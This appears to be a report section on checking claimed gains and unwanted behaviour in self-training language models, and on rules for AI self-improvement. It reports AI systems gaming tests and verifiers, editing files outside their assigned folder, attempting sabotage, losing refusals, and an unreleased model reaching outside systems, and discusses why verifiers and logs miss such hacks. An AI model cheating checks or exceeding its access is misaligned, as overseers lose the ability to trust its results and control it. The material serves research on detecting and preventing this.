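A better score after training may reflect only a change in how the model presents its answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted a solution as correct if any marked answer in it was right. This lenient rule raised the original model's scores on every benchmark. Under a strict rule, some mathematics the model already knew would have looked like a gain from training.

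Leaked test questions also distort the comparison. If the original training text contained a question and its answer, the model may recall the answer and invent the reasoning. This attempt passes the filter, and fine-tuning on it makes similar attempts more likely. Leakage can also inflate the original model's pass@k, which makes a newly learned ability to solve a problem properly look like sharpening. Dated problems help because a team can compare their dates with the end of the model's training text. The version of LiveCodeBench that Yue and colleagues used has 279 programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

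Accuracy also says nothing about whether the model knows when it is wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, asked models whether their own answers were correct and took the probability of "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, as their confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To measure this, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

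ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

STaR trains only on successes, so its training data contains no wrong answers labelled as wrong. EPICAR adds them by training the model both to solve problems and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one of its own solutions is correct. After three rounds on MATH, the results were as follows.

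| Model | Original: accuracy, ECE | STaR: accuracy, ECE | EPICAR: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 0.101 | 38.2%, 0.124 | 42.3%, 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 0.093 | 43.2%, 0.273 | 43.5%, 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 0.196 | 49.5%, 0.179 | 49.8%, 0.131 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 0.496 | 13.5%, 0.494 | 14.4%, 0.415 |

The figures from Yeom and colleagues don't support their claim that training only on successes generally causes overconfidence. STaR nearly tripled the calibration error of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but slightly reduced that of the 8-billion one. Even in the 4-billion model, confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its overall level was off, which simple rescaling partly corrected. EPICAR helped the larger models but made the smallest one much worse. Calibration can therefore improve or worsen, so a team has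 to measure it for its own model.

### Losing rare solutions over many generations

Yeom and colleagues connect overconfidence with model collapse, a term from a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Model collapse occurs when models train on generated data until their output loses variety, starting with rare content.

Random sampling alone can make a model lose rare methods. Suppose each generation of a model trains on 100 solutions written by the one before, and 2 of the first 100 use an unusual method. The next model uses that method about 2% of the time, so there is a 13% chance that none of its 100 solutions use it. If that happens, a model that fits its data exactly will never use the method, and neither will any later generation. Over many generations, most rare methods disappear this way, even if no filter selects against them.

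Keeping the old data prevents the method from vanishing but does less to prevent it from becoming rarer. If every training set includes all earlier ones, the two original examples are still there after ten generations, but they may be only 0.2% of the 1,000 solutions.

Self-training loops often already have some protection against losing rare methods. CUA-Master keeps its earlier verified trajectories, and ReST-EM restarts each round from the original weights, which still give rare methods some probability. This may be one reason ReST-EM's pass@k rose at every k its developers tested. A verifier stops most wrong answers from accumulating, but it doesn't preserve variety among the right ones.

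### A checklist for a claimed gain

- Test on tasks that played no part in training, in choosing between versions or in deciding when to stop. Include some that are newer than the model's original training text, and some of a different kind, because a model can improve on its practice tasks and get worse elsewhere.
- Report pass@k at several values of k, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit for both models. Where guessing is easy, read a sample of the correct solutions.
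- List the problems gained and lost. Then give the original model a fresh set of attempts at the gained ones, to see how many it would have solved with better luck.
- Compare confidence with accuracy before and after training.
- Retest old abilities, including ones unrelated to the training tasks.
- Give the original model the same number of attempts as the trained one, with the same vote or verifier to choose among them. PaLM's training on its own votes, for example, only brought a single attempt close to what the untrained model had already reached by voting.
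- Count the attempts spent on training. One round of ReST-EM on MATH drew 240,000. If a trained model could match a 32-attempt vote with a single attempt, it would save 31 attempts per question and repay that sampling after about 7,700 questions, before the cost of the fine-tuning itself.

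## Checking for unwanted behaviour, and applying rules on self-modification

A model can do well on all of these tests and still have picked up an unwanted habit. The filter checks only whether an attempt succeeded, but fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole attempt, including lucky guesses and any habits that happened to accompany success. As with a search agent's choice between two links, a habit becomes more common each round if attempts that show it pass more often than the rest. Suppose a coding agent changes files outside its assigned folder in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier runs the tests without checking which files changed. Those attempts pass 60% of the time and the others 38%. If the model fits the kept attempts exactly, the habit's share rises to 15% after one round, 22% after two and 30% after three.

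By contrast, the filter removes every refusal, because an agent that declines a task never passes its tests. The model therefore trains only on examples of doing what the prompt asked.

### More cheating after training on honest solutions

Removing every bad attempt from the training set doesn't always help. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on programming problems whose test cases included one that was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case specially, and the researchers counted any program that did so as a hack.

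1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task) that encouraged it to pass the tests even by special-casing. It produced hacks 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and kept honest ones. Another language model judged them, and a check by hand removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
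3. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the encouraging prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A copy trained with the encouraging prompt still in place hacked less often than the original.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. Suppose 10% of the model's ordinary attempts include thoughts about passing the tests, and it hacks in a fifth of those, for a hack rate of 2%. If half the training examples contain such thoughts, about half of the trained model's attempts will too, and the hack rate will rise to 10% unless training also makes the model less likely to act on them.

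Training on honest endings should reduce hacking somewhat, but whether hacking falls overall seems to depend on the starting model. Training on the same 146 solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the effect explains why leading commercial models cheat. They also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributes. The result still matters because many self-training methods remove part of the prompt before the update. Rationalization removes the answer, and self-distillation removes the feedback or the demonstration. If the removed text encouraged a bad habit as well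 as better answers, the model can learn both.

### When the verifier accepts cheating

Most verifiers are less reliable than a hand-checked set of 146 solutions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the consequences in an artificial task where software can grade every explanation a model gives. With this exact grade as the reward, 150 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. The paper then repeated the training with deliberately weakened verifiers. One checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite eight features when three would have been sufficient, and the weakened verifier's score did not reveal the problem.

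*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a proof that more detailed records of a training run can't expose hacks that the verifier doesn't recognise. For example, every accepted attempt might be correct in one version of a run, while a tenth are unrecognised hacks in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the updates are the same, and so are all the logs, probabilities and gradients. Telling the two apart requires information about correctness from outside the training loop.

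The damage may also go beyond the tasks on which the model cheated. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also cooperated with malicious requests and attempted sabotage, although its training had rewarded neither. Later safety training with chat-style prompts fixed its behaviour in chat, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

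One remedy in that study is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the cheating. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the bad behaviour to a prompt the model won't normally see in use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights cheated nearly all the time when the training prompt described the loophole, and almost never once that description was removed. The experiment with honest solutions instead removed the permission before training, so the habit became part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

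Inoculation doesn't fix the verifier. A model that cheats on nearly every training task has little chance to learn the skill the tasks were meant to teach, and it may cheat again if a user's request resembles the training prompt.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can learn some traits from training data in which a reader could notice no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They prompt a "teacher" model with the statement that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without that prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists. It may then name the teacher's animal far more often than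 before when asked for its favourite.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Self-training always meets this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between models that differed in their initial weights, training text or architecture, so the condition isn't strictly necessary.

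Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on the system prompt and the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets the adapter's size. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
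|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| One that names ChatGPT | Same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| One that names ChatGPT | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they conclude that the effect is an unstable way for behaviour to spread. This is only partly reassuring for self-training, because SEAL, CLaaS and many similar systems use adapters, and an agent usually has the same system prompt in training and in use.

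In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) came closer to a self-training loop. Their student trained with GRPO only on its own lists of numbers or invented words. The judge that scored the lists was a copy of the same base model with a preference for one animal. They compared each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

Researchers tested 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair, and had to exclude two. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved measurably towards its judge's animal. This transfer stopped when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

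The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, about the size of several of the 17 results, changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in some combinations the student still named the same animal. The students were also small, with 1 to 2 billion weights. But Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and those tendencies did appear in the students' answers. So when a model grades its own attempts, hidden traits could pass through the grading even if the training set contains nobody else's text.

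Restarting from the original weights each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, may not remove such a trait, because the new model trains on text from the previous round's model and both start from the same base model.

### Loss of safety training

Developers fine-tune most released models to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this behaviour persists when a model trains itself. They compared models before and after using *Absolute Zero* to train them on programming puzzles they wrote themselves. They used HarmBench and SALAD-Bench to measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen to measure how often it refuses to write malicious code.

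| Model | HarmBench, before and after | SALAD-Bench, before and after | RedCode-Gen, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0%, 59.5% | 75.4%, 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8%, 57.0% | 78.2%, 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5%, 63.5% | 82.1%, 72.7% | 31.3%, 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5%, 60.8% | 73.4%, 67.7% | 32.5%, 5.0% |

Every score fell. Shao and colleagues report that this can happen even when the self-written data contains nothing explicitly unsafe. They suspect that safety training is so shallow that almost any later training can erode it, and that practice at completing tasks strengthens a tendency to complete them whether or not they are safe.

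Part of the evidence has another possible explanation, which is that base models have little or no safety training to lose. Some of their "safe" responses may be failures to follow the request, so a model that gets better at following instructions will look less safe. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a comparison group on human-written puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show that self-written data does more damage than any other kind.

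The results for SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and chooses its next training tasks based on its recent failures, are harder to dismiss. After training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. In cases involving phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The trained version also carried out a request that the earlier version had refused, which was to put a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare viewers.

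A short round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. It raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

### What the available checks would miss

Reading the training set is the most direct check. In the programming experiment, anyone who read the reasoning as well as the programs would have noticed the many references to passing the tests. But large training sets have too many trajectories to read by hand. MintAct, for example, collected 37,800 for phones. The judge missed two or three hacks in about 150 solutions, and at that rate it would miss 500 or more in a set of that size.

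Using a model to check another model's work has limits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a critic to argue before a judge about whether another model's solution is right. In one test, the critic earned a reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but it improved only slowly.

A person reading a list of numbers would not find signals of a love of wolves in it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that researchers have begun developing methods to search datasets for such signals. One countermeasure compares several datasets for the same task and keeps a trait found in a minority of them from showing in the model's behaviour, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the trait. Inspecting the weight update may be easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from a student's LoRA adapter,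 without access to the training data.

Shao and colleagues recommend a test gate, which means running every new version of a model through a set of safety tests before it goes live. With a set of 400 requests, as in HarmBench, and a safe rate of 64%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so a loss of 2 points could be chance. If the gate compares each version only with the one before, five such losses can pass in a row and lower the safe rate by 10 points. Safety declined gradually like this in the *Absolute Zero* runs that Shao and colleagues followed over time. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would catch the decline sooner.

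The tests also have to resemble real use. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under one system prompt did so in 0.9% under another, and a check that used the second prompt would have passed it. Chat tests alone would have missed the problems that Anthropic found in agent tasks. Even realistic tests cover only what somebody thought to include. Cursor runs coding tests before each release of Composer, but it noticed the model's growing reluctance to edit code by monitoring live use.

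To test countermeasures to cheating, *Steering RL Training* compares each resulting model with one trained in the same environment without the loophole. A countermeasure succeeds if it reduces cheating to that model's level without losing performance. This test is stricter than checking whether cheating has declined, but it requires someone to know about the loophole and close it in the comparison run.

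If a bad update gets through, a team that keeps old versions can go back to one. The deployment checklist by Shao and colleagues calls for a permanent log of every change, labels on versions known to be safe, and a tested rollback procedure. Removable adapters make rollback easy once someone has noticed the problem, but removing an adapter doesn't undo what the agent did while it was attached, or delete the text the agent wrote. If a replay buffer still holds that text, the next adapter will train on it. The log therefore needs to record which version produced each training example, so that the team can delete the bad version's examples along with its adapter.

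A person who approves each update can ask questions that no automatic test covers, but how much this helps depends on what the person sees and how often. Cursor's five-hour cycle would require about 34 decisions a week, and most of them would consist of reading a page of test scores. An approver who sees only the training records can't tell whether the verifier accepted hacks, because the records look the same either way, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves. Approval is more useful when the person also sees a sample of attempts that someone checked independently.

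In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Extending the idea to training makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone deploys it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal security testing.

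For a self-training loop, the team would have to write such a case about a model that doesn't exist yet. They could argue that the verifier is hard to exploit, that the agent can't reach anything outside its test environment, and that certain results will stop the run, but the case wouldn't cover anything they didn't foresee. After many rounds, the evidence would also be about an earlier model, so the team would need to set in advance how far the model may change before the case expires.

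### Three rules on self-improvement

Few rules mention loops of this kind, and the most direct of them isn't binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The statement rules out any AI that can copy itself or improve its own abilities "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities as well as making exact copies.

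The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *A Narrow Path*, its plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. One of the plan's conditions is that no AI may improve AIs, even with approval.

The European Union's AI Act is law, but the relevant articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job applicants. These must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops in which a system's biased output influences its later input. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed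 the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The table applies these texts to three kinds of loop.

| | IDAIS statement | *A Narrow Path*, read literally | AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a model on its own attempts before release | Allowed if people approve the training and take part | Forbidden | Silent |
| A product trains a new adapter every night | Unclear whether one approval can cover every night | Forbidden | High-risk systems: no new assessment if the changes were determined in advance. Others: silent |
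| An agent decides when to update itself | Forbidden without human approval and assistance | Forbidden | Same as for nightly updates; silent on who starts an update |

### A laboratory's offline round

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks, started each round and decided what to do with the result, which satisfies the IDAIS statement. It is less clear whether the SelfWrite experiment by Zhang and Li does. Software adopted edits over five generations without human approval between them, and the statement doesn't specify whether approving the whole experiment at the start would be enough.

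Taken literally, ControlAI's condition would have banned STaR, because GPT-J wrote the reasoning that improved GPT-J. It is also unclear where improvement by an AI begins, since laboratories already use models to write code and grade training data. In the discussion under *A Narrow Path*, one critic argued that the condition protects against few dangers beyond those the plan already covers and would be too unpopular. Another thought that monitoring large data centres wouldn't stop better training methods from spreading.

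Some restriction may be justified even before release, because OpenAI's incident happened inside the company and a trait that enters a model at this stage can spread to every product built on it. But rejection sampling is now routine, and banning it would block harmless uses, such as practising school arithmetic, as well as dangerous ones. A laboratory can also delay a model's release until testing is finished. Required tests and a stopping rule therefore seem easier to justify than a ban on the training rounds themselves.

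### Nightly adapter updates

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and trains a new adapter every night on recruiters' decisions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses a system for evaluating candidates as one of its examples of substantial modification. If recruiters tend to pick from the top of the list, the software's ranking shapes the decisions it learns from. Article 15 of the Act addresses this kind of feedback loop, but it refers to biased outputs, so it applies less clearly to other damage, such as a gradual loss of refusals.

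Article 43 is harder to apply, because the company can fix the training method, the adapter's size and a minimum test score in advance, but it can't know what the adapter will learn on its 200th night. The article covers changes to the system "and its performance", so documenting a range of acceptable results might be enough, but it sets no standard for how precise that range must be. An update outside the range would need a new assessment, and nobody could complete one every night. A nightly coding assistant for a single user would normally fall outside both articles.

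The argument for restricting nightly updates is that each one gets little testing, small losses add up over many updates, and users can't easily tell that today's model differs from yesterday's. However, a bad adapter is easy to withdraw, and a personal adapter affects only one user.

A rule that covered only weights could also push companies towards memory files, which carry risks too. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent written strategies distilled from its earlier work, without changing its weights. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when the strategies were in its context. In another test, a customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then deteriorated suddenly after it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund and learned to link refunds with good ratings. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the thinking behind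 Article 43, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording seems broad enough to include notes as well as weights.

### An agent that starts its own update

The IDAIS statement fits this case best. It concerns what a system is able to do, so an agent that could start its own training and adopt the result would violate it even if the agent never did so. Human approval alone isn't sufficient, because the statement also requires human assistance. A developer could comply by giving only a person permission to perform the final step, loading the new weights into the live system.

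The AI Act makes no such distinction. An agent in a high-risk product could start its own updates without a new assessment, provided the company had described them beforehand.

An agent that chooses when to train, and on which experiences, also gains influence over what counts as success. Composer learned to use invalid tool calls to exploit the rule for discarding interactions, even though that rule was fixed. If the model also controlled the rule, training could favour whatever selection made its results look best.

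Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system able to improve itself would have cause to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. He therefore considers self-improvement less likely than most models assume and wants regulators to concentrate on other risks. His argument depends on the system having goals it wants to protect and understanding that an update might threaten them, so it has little bearing on an agent that calls a training program whenever its error rate passes a threshold.

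A more practical objection is that developers can easily satisfy a rule about who starts an update without making anyone safer. A timer that retrains the agent every hour would comply with a ban on self-started updates but could produce the same flawed adapter. Requiring approval for every update would also rule out methods that train briefly on a single example before answering a difficult question, even though little can build up if the software discards the change after the answer. Requiring a person's approval only before a change becomes permanent would allow those methods and would apply whether the timer or the agent started the update.
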